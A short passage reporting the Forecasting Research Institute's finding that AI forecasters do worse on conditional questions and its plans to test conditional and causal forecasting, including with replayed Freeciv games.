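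Policymakers also often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an AI accident would be if a certain law passed. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid AI progress doesn't help much, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would imply for each. The institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasting. It is also testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes.
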